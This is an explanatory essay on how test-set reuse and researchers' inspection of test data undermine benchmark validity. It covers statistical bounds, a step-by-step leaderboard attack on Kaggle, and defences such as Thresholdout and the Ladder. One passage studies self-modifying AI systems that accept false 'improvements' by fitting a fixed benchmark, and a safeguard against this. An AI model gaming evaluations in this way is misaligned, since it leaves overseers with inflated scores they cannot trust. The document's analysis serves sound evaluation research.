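# Algorithmic and human adaptivity in benchmarks: how looking at test data can undermine validation

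## What a held-out test is meant to show

Machine learning programs learn a task from examples. To compare them, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems with known answers, and keep some of the problems out of the learning. People use the score on these held-out problems to predict how well a program will do on new ones. If it names 99% of unseen handwritten digits correctly, they expect it to name about 99% of the next batch correctly too. This is reasonable only if the program's design did not depend on those particular test digits. Such dependence is called adaptivity, and it can arise through an automatic procedure or through a person.

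### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset split in two, a metric and a public leaderboard. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, has all four. The problem is to name the digit, 0 to 9, in a small grey image. The usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each labelled with the correct digit. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images that a program names correctly, or error rate, the share it gets wrong.

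A leaderboard ranks methods by score. Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept an informal one on his website. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) reprints the February 1999 version, where error ranges from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for a combination of neural networks. Current methods reach about 0.13% error, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

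A program learns from the training set. For a neural network, learning means adjusting a large number of internal parameters until the outputs come close to the labels. High accuracy on the training set proves very little about performance on new images, because a program could store every training image with its label and look the answers up. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter section in an online textbook, points out that such a program has perfect accuracy on the training set but may have to guess at random when given a new image. The builders therefore keep a test set of labelled cases out of training and use it to estimate performance on new ones.

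Between the two there is usually a validation set, also known as a development set. Training does not settle everything. Somebody still has to decide how many layers the network should have, or when to stop training it. So the builders train several versions, score each on the validation cases and keep the best. The winner's validation score then tends to be a little flattering, since a version can win partly by happening to suit those cases. The test set is there to supply a score that has played no part in the choosing. (Some writers swap the words "validation" and "test", which causes a good deal of confusion.)

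Hardt and Recht trace the practice of holding out test data to Bell Labs, where in 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky built a scanner and collected 1,800 characters, 36 letters and digits from each of 50 writers. They published poor results for a recognition method of Woody Bledsoe's, who was surprised and asked for the data. He then trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other 10, in what may be the first use of a train-test split, and got about 60% of the characters wrong. Because he split the data by writer, every test character came from someone whose handwriting was not in the training data, which made it harder to recognize than a new character from one of the training writers.

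Held-out tests became the norm only in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, wanted to know whether the projects it funded were making progress. Hardt and Recht quote one participant who called the arrangement "glamour-and-deceit-proof". A funder could read a method's score without understanding the method or trusting the people who built it.

### Why a score on unseen cases is evidence about new ones

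A held-out test works like an opinion poll, with the test cases as a sample from the population of all cases that the same source could have supplied. Let n be the number of test cases, ê the share of them that the method gets wrong, and e the share it would get wrong across the whole population. We can't observe e, but we hope that ê is close to it.

Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify the step from ê to e:

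- The test cases are independent of the method.
- They are independent random draws from one and the same source.
- There are enough of them.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) remarks that statistical conditions like these are the only validity conditions language model researchers know well.

The first condition, the independence premise, is the most important. If the builders fix the method before anyone draws the test cases, each case is like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability e, and over many tosses the share of wrongs settles near e. This holds whether the method is a three-line rule or a network with a billion parameters, and whether or not its builders had good reasons for their choices, provided that the test cases had no influence on training.

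Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, puts a number on "near". For one method fixed in advance:

P( |ê − e| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

The left side is the probability that a randomly drawn test set gives an error rate off by t or more. For 95% confidence, set the right side equal to 0.05 and solve for t:

t = √( ln 40 / 2n )

The logarithm is about 3.69, so with n = 10,000 the margin is √(3.69/20,000) ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points either way. A method that scores 90% on such a test has, with 95% confidence, an accuracy between 88.6% and 91.4% on the source as a whole. The margin is 4.3 points with 1,000 cases and 13.6 with 100, and halving it takes four times as many cases.

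These margins are on the cautious side, because the inequality has to hold for every possible value of e. The usual bell-curve approximation, which *Generalization in Classification* also works through, gives a margin of at most 1 point for 10,000 cases, the size of many popular test sets, and about 0.6 points for a method with a true error rate near 10%. Many published papers report improvements of one point or less, so a fairly small leak from the test set could affect their claims.

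Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between test error and true error only when the method is chosen independently of the test cases. A program that stores the 10,000 MNIST test images with their labels, and guesses at random on everything else, violates this premise. Its test error is zero, but its error on fresh digits is about 90%. Applied anyway, the inequality would put the probability of a gap that large at no more than 2 · exp(−16,200), which is effectively zero, yet the gap is certain because the program was built from the test cases.

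Real cases are rarely so crude. Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The inference can still hold with some dependence between method and test, though with wider margins or a need for more test cases. A broken premise therefore does not by itself make a score worthless, but it removes the guarantee of 1.4 points, and the score then needs some other justification.

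### Two claims that a score can support

People draw two rather different conclusions from a good test score, often without separating them.

The same-distribution claim is that the method will do as well on new cases as it did on the test set, if both come from the same source. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) gives the example of an image classifier that is trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs, all the same size, and then sorts new photographs of the same kind. He calls this local generalization.

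The unforeseen-conditions claim is that the method will handle kinds of cases its designers did not anticipate. Chollet calls this ability broad generalization. His example is a household robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. No designer can list in advance every kettle, cupboard and obstacle the robot will meet.

The statistics above apply only to the first claim. In Hoeffding's inequality, e is the error rate over one particular source, so a different source has its own e. Hardt and Recht write that generalization in the textbook sense is about more data from the same source and "decidedly *not*" about data from elsewhere.

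MNIST's digits come from a narrow source. In the original government data, the training digits came from about two thousand Census Bureau employees and the test digits from five hundred high school students. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups and made a new split, so that training and test cases would come from the same population. That was the right fix for the same-distribution claim, but it meant that the standard test could no longer show how well a program trained on the employees' handwriting reads the students'. A high score on MNIST is strong evidence about more digits from those two groups, scaled and centred in the same way, but at best weak evidence about digits on a rain-soaked parcel.

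A bigger test does not help either. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which two incompatible hypotheses fit every observation so far but make different predictions about the next one. Suppose a language model does well on a set of legal questions, each of which comes with the text needed to answer it. Its success could be due to general legal reasoning or to skill at answering questions about a supplied text. Both explanations fit every scored item, but they make different predictions about how well the model would write a memo that requires finding and comparing current sources. Another ten thousand items written to the same template would reduce the statistical margin of error but might not help decide between the two explanations. The same result can therefore give substantial support to a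 claim about further items of that type but very little to a claim about open-ended professional work.

One response is to exclude from the test any example that is too similar to a training example. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) proposes this, arguing that users of generative AI expect good answers to entirely new inputs.

The two claims also differ in how much the designers may know. For the same-distribution claim, they may know anything about the source as long as they have not fitted the method to the particular test cases. For the unforeseen-conditions claim, they must also not have studied the kind of case being tested, because it would then no longer be unforeseen. This claim requires what Chollet calls developer-aware generalization, meaning success on situations that neither the system nor its developers had met before. He imagines an engineer who studies a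 set of images and writes fixed recognition rules by hand. The program has never trained on anything, so in a sense every image is new to it. But the rules contain the engineer's knowledge, so only images outside the set the engineer studied can test them fairly.

### How a test loses its independence

Algorithmic adaptivity means adapting a method to a test set through scores alone. A procedure, or a person following one, tries a variant of the method, scores it on the test set, and keeps or drops it by a rule. Nobody has to look at the test cases, and the loop can run unsupervised. The variants that survive do so partly because they suit the particular cases in the test set. Hardt and Recht quote a well-known textbook that recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, and reply that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

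Human adaptivity occurs when a researcher uses their understanding of the test to design a method. For example, a researcher might open the test file, notice that many of the sevens have a bar through the stem, and add a rule for barred sevens. Or they might find out how the organisers produced the cases and design the method around that. One look may be enough, even if the finished method runs on the test only once. Many people do write sevens with a bar, so the new rule may also be a real improvement, which makes its effect on the score hard to judge.

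The names are not standard. Other writers use the terms "adaptive overfitting", "manual overfitting" or "overfitting by observer", and do not always separate the two routes.

Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, is a different problem, though people often discuss all of these together. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. The scores alone cannot distinguish them. Their paper calls the presence of test material in training data direct contamination, and also uses "contamination" for other cases, such as a model that finds the answers online during the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations and discussions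 of test items. This material can enter training data through web crawls, teaching materials and published solutions, and developers sometimes add it on purpose to raise a score.

Everyone could see what was in the MNIST training set. Large language models are instead trained on huge crawls of the internet, where most benchmarks can also be found. Moritz Hardt notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that evaluators therefore neither know nor control what a model was trained on.

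Contamination occurs when test items get into a model's training data, and the designers may not know it has happened. Adaptivity occurs when the person or algorithm choosing the method uses information from the test, which then shapes the design. Either can happen without the other. A team that has never opened a benchmark can release a contaminated model because a crawler copied the answers from a blog. A researcher can study every test image and then build a network whose training data contain none of them. Removing the test items from the training data and retraining would help in the first case but not in the second, because what the researcher learned is in the design.

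## Algorithmic adaptivity: learning from test scores

Algorithmic adaptivity forms a loop, in which each test score helps to decide the next submission. Researchers call each submission a query. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, put the loop into symbols. If f₁, f₂, … are the submitted methods and R₁, R₂, … their scores, then

fₖ₊₁ = A(f₁, R₁, …, fₖ, Rₖ)

Here A is any rule that turns the history so far into the next submission. It can be a program that searches through settings or the habits of a research team. The team may keep tweaking its current approach if the score improves and try something else if it gets worse, as Hardt (2015) describes in *The reusable holdout*. Tuning a network's settings, choosing input variables and deciding when to stop training all follow this pattern if they use scores from the test set.

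The test cases do not appear in the formula, so they affect the next method only through the scores. One score carries very little information about 10,000 cases. Whether many scores together cause a serious problem depends on how the methods were chosen.

### Methods fixed in advance

Suppose a team writes down k methods before anyone scores them, runs them all and reports the best. The winner will probably have been a bit lucky. To bound the luck, recall that Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most 2 · exp(−2nt²) that one method's score is off by t or more. The probability that at least one of k scores is off by that much can't be larger than k times this:

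P( at least one score is off by t or more ) ≤ 2k · exp(−2nt²)

Statisticians call this step the union bound. Setting the right side equal to 0.05 and solving for t gives

t = √( ln(40k) / 2n )

For k = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the logarithm is about 10.6, so t ≈ √(10.6/20,000) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. The margin for a single method was 1.4 points, so the 999 extra methods add less than one point. With a million methods, the margin is still 3.0 points. The bound holds for all k scores at once, so it also holds for whichever method scores best. The error is of order √(log k / n), so it grows very slowly with k.

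### The leaderboard attack

The union bound requires a list of methods that does not depend on the scores. Blum and Hardt show what can happen without such a list on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. Entrants download the test cases without labels and submit predicted labels. Kaggle scores some of these predictions for a public leaderboard and keeps the rest for the final ranking.

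Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 hidden labels, each 0 or 1, and an entrant knows nothing about them. The entrant can still climb:

1. Submit 500 lists of random labels. Each scores close to 50%, typically within a point or so.
2. Take every list that scored below 50% and flip all its labels. A list with 49% right now has 51% right.
3. For each case, take a majority vote of the 500 lists, and submit the result.

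The vote scores about 61% on the leaderboard. On fresh cases it scores 50%, since nothing in the procedure has any connection with them.

The derivation of the 61% starts with the accuracy of a single list. The number of correct labels in a random list of 4,000 has a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of √4,000 / 2, or about 32. On a bell curve, the average distance from the mean is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard deviations, or about 25 labels here. After the flipping, every list has at least 2,000 correct labels, so the average is about 2,025, or 50.63%.

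On any given case, each of the 500 lists votes correctly with probability 0.5063, so the expected number of correct votes is about 253.2, with a standard deviation of √500 / 2 ≈ 11.2. The majority is right if more than 250 votes are correct. Since 250 is 0.28 standard deviations below the mean, the normal approximation gives this a probability of about 61%. The majority vote therefore gets about 61% of the labels right.

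The same steps with general k and n give a gain over 50% of roughly

(1/π) · √(k/n)

as long as k is small compared with n. For 1,000 queries on 10,000 labels this is 10 points, against a margin of 2.3 points for 1,000 methods fixed in advance. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, set the two rates side by side: √(log k / n) without adaptivity and √(k / n) with it. When k doubles, a team with fixed methods needs a slightly larger test set to keep the same accuracy, while a team that adapts may need one twice as large.

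Blum and Hardt's version drops the lists that score below half instead of flipping them. This leaves about 250 lists in the majority vote and gives a score of about 58%. In their experiment, each list covered 12,000 cases, of which 4,000 counted for the leaderboard. On the other 8,000, the final submission did no better than chance. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places did not prevent the attack, because it works as long as the published scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

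Only the last submission in this attack, the vote, is adaptive. The entrant could have written all 500 random lists in advance, and the union bound puts their scores within 3.5 points of the truth. The vote depends on which lists scored above half. There are up to 2⁵⁰⁰ patterns of above and below, each with its own vote, and the entrant uses the scores to choose the one that suits these labels. A union bound over all the possible votes still holds, but its margin is 21 points. With k lists there are up to 2ᵏ votes, and the logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to k, so the margin now grows like √(k/n). *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) turns this kind of counting into general bounds based on description length.

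An attacker does best when the labels are random and there are only two classes. Feldman and colleagues prove that overfitting gets harder as the number of classes grows, because a random guess is right less often and its score gives less information. They also tried to attack ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories with 50,000 test images. Their best attack started from a standard model with about 75% accuracy, used the model's top guesses to narrow the options, and gained about 3 points from 5,000 queries. By the formula above, the simple vote would gain about 10 points on a two-class test of the same size. Feldman and colleagues add that attacks on many classes take more sophistication, so a well-meaning practitioner is less likely to carry one out by accident.

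### The reusable holdout

With two classes, it is easier to overfit the test set by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulate an example in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. An analyst has 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 numerical attributes. All the attributes are noise and the labels are coin tosses, so no method can have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst picks the attributes that correlate most strongly with the label in the training data. As a precaution, she checks each one on the test set and keeps it only if the correlation there has the same sign and is reasonably large. She then combines the remaining attributes into a simple classifier. When she starts from 500 attributes, the classifier scores over 63% on both the training set and the test set, but 50% on fresh data.

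This works much like the leaderboard attack. Each attribute is a weak random guess at the labels, and by checking attributes on the test set, the analyst selects the guesses that happen to be right slightly more than half the time. Yet the procedure looks careful, and many people would call it good practice.

The theory behind the remedy began with Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014). *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* asks how many averages an analyst can estimate accurately from a single sample when choosing each question after seeing the earlier answers. The field is now known as adaptive data analysis. The paper's approach lets the analyst choose questions freely but limits how much the answers reveal about the sample. The more obvious precautions are to use fresh data for every question, which requires a lot of data, or to make the analyst commit to a plan in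 advance, which rules out most real research.

Their main tool is differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about people without exposing any individual's record. A randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible outputs,

P( M(S) ∈ O ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(S′) ∈ O )

When ε is small, swapping one record hardly changes the probability of any answer. If the records are test cases, the answers depend very little on any single case, so an analyst who has only the answers can't fit a method closely to individual cases. Processing the answers further preserves this property, so the proof needs no assumption about how the analyst thinks.

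Thresholdout is a practical version of the idea, also called the reusable holdout ("holdout" is this literature's usual name for the test set). The analyst may do anything with the training data but can reach the holdout only through the algorithm. For each query, Thresholdout compares the method's average score on the training set with its average on the holdout:

- If the two differ by less than a threshold, which itself has some random noise in it, the algorithm returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
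- If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout score with noise added, and takes one unit off a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

An analyst who rarely overfits the training data therefore uses up little of the budget. According to *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, the number of queries can be exponential in the number of holdout cases n, as long as fewer than roughly n² queries overfit.

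In the noise experiment, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting to the holdout, and the accuracy it reported was off by at most about 4 points, the size of its threshold. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a faint real signal, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The theorem does not cover either experiment, because the researchers used a lower threshold and tolerance than their proof requires, and a different kind of noise. The results show that the method can work well under conditions its guarantee does not cover, at least on simple synthetic data.

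Noise helps a good deal but has limits. Feldman and colleagues put the worst-case error with noise at roughly k^(1/4)/√n. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.06 for k = 1,000 queries on n = 10,000 cases, compared with √(k/n), or 0.32, without noise. The 2014 paper showed that exponentially many adaptive queries can be answered in principle, but its algorithm for doing so takes time exponential in the number of attributes. Later work proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can answer many more than n² arbitrary adaptive queries.

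### The Ladder

A leaderboard only has to show the best result so far, so it doesn't need an accurate score for a submission that fails to improve on that result. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder around this requirement, which is weaker than answering arbitrary queries and lets the Ladder avoid the n² limit.

The organiser chooses a step size, say 0.01. When a submission's error is lower than the best published error by more than one step, the Ladder publishes the new error, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. An entrant whose random list scores 50.6% after an earlier 51% learns only that the new list was not a clear improvement.

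The proof again counts histories. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so with steps of 0.01 the published figure can fall about 100 times at most, however many submissions there are. A list of when the falls happened and what the new figures were captures everything an entrant has learned. When k is large, there are far fewer possible histories than 2ᵏ, and a union bound over them gives a useful margin. A smaller step makes the published figures more precise but allows more histories. With the best step size, the error in the published figures is of order (log k / n)^(1/3), apart from smaller logarithmic terms. This error grows slowly with k, as it does for fixed methods, but shrinks more slowly with n than theirs does. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, narrowed this gap with a randomized version whose error falls as 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3).

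Blum and Hardt tested a variant of the Ladder that sets its own step size. They adapted the attack to it by including in the vote only lists that had lowered the best published error. Among 500 random scores, only about seven set a new record on average, so the vote included a handful of lists instead of hundreds. The resulting bias was no larger than expected from the luckiest of the random lists. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, and the differences were not statistically significant, so using the Ladder would have changed very little for honest entrants.

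The protection depends on having only one history to count. If every account has its own ladder, an entrant with many accounts can collect many histories. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Blum and Hardt suggested that reusing a test set often does little harm because analysts who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect simulating the Ladder. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this explanation weakens when a benchmark has several criteria. A model may be the best under one weighting of the tasks and mediocre under another, so many more submissions count as records. For any fixed number of criteria, the test set need only grow with log k, but once the number of criteria reaches the order of log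 k, the test set has to grow with √k, as it does for arbitrary adaptive queries.

Allouah and Duchi tested an attack on archived results from four language model benchmarks. The attack builds thousands of random "routers", which send each question to one of two models, and combines the promising routers by majority vote. One version of the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score. The other published a router's task-by-task scores unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on one. A false winner is a submission that ranks first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. Averaged over the benchmarks, the attack produced a false winner in 48.5% of trials when the leaderboard published overall scores and 95.2% when it published task scores. On HELM Lite, the figures were 0.8% and 99.2%. These attacks were deliberate and used between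 2,048 and 32,768 submissions. They leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

### The Generic Holdout

Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, restrict the answers further. In their setup, a scientist explores one part of the data freely and proposes hypotheses, such as "this method is more than 80% accurate". The holdout returns a single bit for each hypothesis, which shows whether it passed its test but not by how much.

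The guarantee is simple. Suppose the scientist tests up to k hypotheses and stops after c of them have passed, and each test would pass a false hypothesis with probability at most p. Then the probability of accepting any false hypothesis is at most

kᶜ · p

For c = 1 this is the ordinary union bound, as if the scientist had fixed all k hypotheses in advance. She effectively had, because every answer is "no" until a hypothesis passes, so she learns nothing from the holdout that could change what she tests next. Each extra pass allows more possible sequences of hypotheses, so the tests must be stricter. With 10,000 holdout cases, 1,000 hypotheses and a 5% overall risk, a method's score must exceed the claimed accuracy by about 2.2 percentage points if she stops at the first pass, and by about 3.4 points if she stops at the third.

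The leaderboard attack works even with one-bit answers, because it uses only whether each score is above or below half. An entrant who could ask "is this list more than 50% accurate?" 500 times, with no margin required, would reach the same 61%. Strict tests combined with an early stop block the attack. A random list will almost never pass a test that demands clear evidence, so all 500 lists would be refused and the entrant would have no useful information for the vote.

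*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep whatever scores better on a fixed benchmark. Its framework, REUSE, shows the system only which modification was accepted, if any, and divides the permitted risk of error among all the histories of decisions that could have occurred. In the experiment, a language model proposed changes to a classifier over 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates in each. With 2,000 test cases, accepting the best-scoring candidate led to 75 false improvements in 30 runs, nearly a fifth of all those accepted. REUSE accepted no false improvements, and its final classifiers were almost as good, with a true gain of 7.02 points against 7.04. A union bound over all the comparisons, with no allowance for adaptivity, also accepted no false improvements, but it was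 so strict that the gain was only 2.35 points.

### The assumption behind the guarantees

All of these guarantees depend on controlling what the analyst learns about the test set. Sun and colleagues explicitly require that the evaluation set influence the search only through the decisions the framework returns. Dwork and colleagues let the analyst access the holdout only through their algorithm, and Nakkiran and Błasiok tell scientists to set theirs aside and "never look at it directly". The Ladder differs slightly because Kaggle entrants have the test inputs and only the labels are hidden. Blum and Hardt's formal model nevertheless assumes that each submission depends only on earlier submissions and published scores.

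The proofs depend on this condition. If everything the analyst knows about the test set came from the answers she received, one can count the possible answers or limit how much any test case affects them. The researcher who spots the barred sevens in the test file has learned something that no algorithm counted or added noise to. Even if she submits only one method and receives only one bit in return, the guarantees no longer apply to her result.

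## Human adaptivity: learning from the test data itself

François Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark consists of coloured-grid puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Anyone can download the 1,000 training puzzles and the 120 public evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* for competitors asks developers to keep information about the evaluation puzzles out of their programs. It mentions that this information can get in when a developer keeps modifying a program using its evaluation score as feedback, which is algorithmic adaptivity, or when the developer looks at the puzzles, which is human adaptivity.

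A researcher usually learns much more from looking at test cases than from seeing a score. A score on 10,000 cases is one of 10,001 possible numbers and comes with no explanation. Looking at twenty of the cases may reveal something true of nearly all 10,000, such as that the photographs are upside down, and suggest how to handle it. The researcher can then skip most of the trial and error that an algorithm would need.

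### Looking at the test inputs

People can adapt a model to the test data by looking at the inputs, even without seeing the labels. Someone who sees black borders in the test photographs will probably add a preprocessing step that crops every image. If they notice that many animals are half hidden behind leaves, they may cover random parts of the training images.

In ARC-AGI, people can build what they learn from the test puzzles into a programming language. A common approach is to write a small language of basic operations that often occur in the puzzles, such as rotating or mirroring a grid. A program then searches for a combination of operations that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. A person has to choose the operations, usually by studying puzzles. If they study only the training puzzles, the evaluation puzzles remain a fair test. But suppose they also browse the evaluation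 puzzles, notice three in which a line grows until it hits a wall, and add an operation for that. The language then contains part of the solution to those three puzzles, even though the search runs without human help and has never trained on them.

The American standards agency NIST tries to prevent this in its tests of speaker recognition, in which a program decides whether a given person is speaking in a recording. Participants receive the test recordings, process them on their own machines and send back the results. The rules for the 2024 round forbid them to listen to the recordings, watch the videos or transcribe the speech by hand (NIST, 2024). They may use anything that an automatic system extracts from a recording, as long as the system's training data meet the rules. A program may therefore measure the background noise and adjust to it, even though participants may not listen for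 it themselves.

Treating the program and the person differently makes sense, even though they could learn the same thing. NIST also requires each decision to depend only on the test recording in question and the samples of the target speaker, so a program that complies would treat the next recording the same way. But a listener who has heard fifty calls might redesign the whole system around what those calls have in common. NIST has to rely on participants' honesty, because they have the files.

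### Reading labels and errors

A researcher who can also see the labels can find out where the method fails. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022), a practical guide for engineers, recommends a procedure called error analysis and illustrates it with an app that recognizes cats. An engineer takes 100 pictures that the app got wrong, looks at each one, and records the likely causes in a spreadsheet. In the example, 8% of these pictures show dogs, 43% show lions, panthers and other great cats, and 61% are blurry (a picture can have more than one problem).

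These percentages show how much each improvement could achieve. If an app is 90% accurate and dogs account for 5% of its errors, a perfect fix for dogs raises accuracy to 90.5% at most. If dogs account for half the errors, it could reach 95%. The engineer may also discover new categories along the way, such as realizing after a dozen pictures that Instagram filters are causing many of the mistakes, and think of a way to undo the filters. At a minute per picture, the exercise takes less than two hours, and Ng regrets that many engineers are reluctant to do it.

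Ng performs error analysis on the development set. Doing it on the test set would be an efficient way to fit a method to the test, because the spreadsheet ranks possible changes by how much they could add to the test score. Most rows also lead directly to a design decision. To handle blurry pictures, a researcher can augment the training data with blurred copies of its images. To reduce confusion with great cats, they can add more lions to the training data and perhaps use a network that handles larger images, which show finer detail. With a language model, the change may be a single sentence in the prompt. A researcher who reads the wrong answers and finds "12 km" where the answer key has "12" can tell the model to leave out the units.

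Looking at errors can also lead people to change the test. Some apparent mistakes will be pictures that a human labelled wrongly. If an app is 98% accurate on 1,000 pictures, checking the labels of the 20 it got wrong is much easier than checking the 980 it got right. But if people check only the 20, corrections can only raise the score. When the app makes the same mistake as the original label, its answer still counts as correct because nobody checks that label. Ng considers this bias acceptable when building a product but a problem for an academic paper.

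### Knowing how the test was made

A researcher who knows how the organisers produced a test can fit a method to it without seeing a single item. For example, ImageNet-C and the smaller CIFAR-10-C add noise, blur, artificial fog and similar corruptions to ordinary test photographs to test whether a classifier can cope with corruptions it did not train on. Researchers know which corruptions the benchmarks use, so they leave those out of their training augmentations.

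Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that this precaution may not be enough. They trained several classifiers with different augmentations, none of which included motion blur, and tested them on motion-blurred images. Geometric changes, such as shifting the image sideways, helped a lot, while colour changes did not help. The training recipe overlaid several altered copies of each image, and a stack of slightly shifted copies looks much like motion blur.

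To test this more widely, they defined a distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption. Let f(t) be the average change that a transformation t makes to a neural network's internal description of an image. The distance is

d = min over a of ‖ f(a) − f̄(c) ‖

where a runs over 100,000 random samples from the augmentation scheme and f̄(c) is the average of f over samples of the corruption. So d is small if even one sampled augmentation resembles the corruption. Mintun and colleagues used the closest sample instead of the average because of another experiment, in which they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels). The error on noisy pictures stayed low until the share of noise in the mixture was almost zero. A designer therefore needs only a small proportion of training images that look like the test.

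They then compared all 512 combinations of nine standard image transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so combinations that came closer to a corruption tended to have lower error on it. Augmentation schemes designed for robustness did significantly worse on new corruptions chosen to look unlike the old ones, though some still beat ordinary training. These results don't prove that anyone designed an augmentation with the benchmark's list in mind. But a researcher who knows the list can easily favour transformations that resemble the corruptions on it, perhaps without noticing, and still obey the rule against using the corruptions themselves.

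Developers of language models also know what kinds of tests their models will face. If the main benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, a developer can add many multiple-choice questions to the training data without copying any from the benchmarks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses the term "training on the test task" for practices that exploit knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues are concerned that such practices distort comparisons, since one model may beat another because its developers prepared more for that kind of test. They do not regard training on the test task as malpractice, unlike training on the test data.

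*Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine et al., 2020), a set of guidelines from a group that includes engineers in safety-critical industries such as railways and aerospace, recommends keeping the test set secret until the model is fully validated. It also requires the team building the test to define how much it can tell the team building the model, because conversation between them can bias the result. The conditions in which the system will operate, such as weather, light and time of day, must be described in writing, and the datasets used to build and test the model must be traceable to that description. The model builders may therefore know a great deal about the source of the test cases, but not about the cases themselves.

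### Inheriting other people's choices

A researcher who avoids looking at the test set can still use the ideas of people who did look. New work usually starts from a published method and keeps its network architecture, preprocessing and training settings. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that researchers take inspiration from papers that presumably report only the best of many models tried on the test set. Earlier researchers may have chosen each borrowed setting because it suited those test cases. The new paper may use the test set only once, but its method can depend on thousands of earlier evaluations in other laboratories, and nobody knows exactly how many. How people used the test set also matters, not just how often.

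AutoML, software that chooses and tunes machine learning methods automatically, has this problem at the level of whole datasets. Good public datasets are scarce, so many developers test and gradually improve their systems on the same datasets that the benchmarks use. *AMLB* (2022), which describes a widely used AutoML benchmark, acknowledges that its datasets generally cannot be considered truly unseen, even though each system trains from scratch on every dataset.

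Some ARC-AGI entrants openly combine existing public solutions to solve more puzzles than any single solution could. This approach once produced the highest score, but ARC Prize warns that such a combination is unlikely to solve puzzles outside the public datasets.

### A wildlife classifier

In a hypothetical example, a researcher trains a classifier to identify animals in colour photographs from one forest. To find out how well it works in a new place, she tests it on 1,000 labelled photographs from a second forest, and it scores 70%. She looks at some of the test photographs and notices that they are greyscale infrared images. She converts her training photographs to greyscale, retrains the classifier, and scores 82% on the same test. Later she tests the new version on previously unseen photographs from a third forest, and it scores 71%.

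| | Had she seen photographs from this forest? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original version, second forest | No | 70% |
| Grey version, second forest | Yes | 82% |
| Grey version, third forest | No | 71% |

By the usual standards, her test was clean. She never trained the classifier on a test photograph, and she checked the test score only twice. For two methods fixed in advance, the union bound gives a margin of 4.7 percentage points with 1,000 cases. Her second version was not fixed in advance, but the first score could take only 1,001 values. If the second version depended only on that score, there were at most 1,002 methods to consider, and the margin is only 7.3 points.

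Her second version also depended on the photographs. A proper count of the possibilities would include every classifier she might have built if the photographs had looked different, and nobody can list them all. The next best option is to measure her insight in bits. A program that knows nothing about the forest could try 50 standard preprocessing steps, including conversion to grey, and reach the same classifier after 51 queries. That count would reflect the search, but hers doesn't, because she searched in her head and needed only one step.

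Suppose another researcher wrote down the correct answers for 120 of the 300 photographs that the original version got wrong, and added them to the program as a lookup list. His score would also rise from 70% to 82% in two queries. On fresh photographs from the second forest, however, his program would fall back to about 70%, while hers would probably stay near 82%, because those photographs would be infrared too. Both researchers made two queries, so the number of queries can't show whether an improvement came from a fact about the whole forest or from a list of answers.

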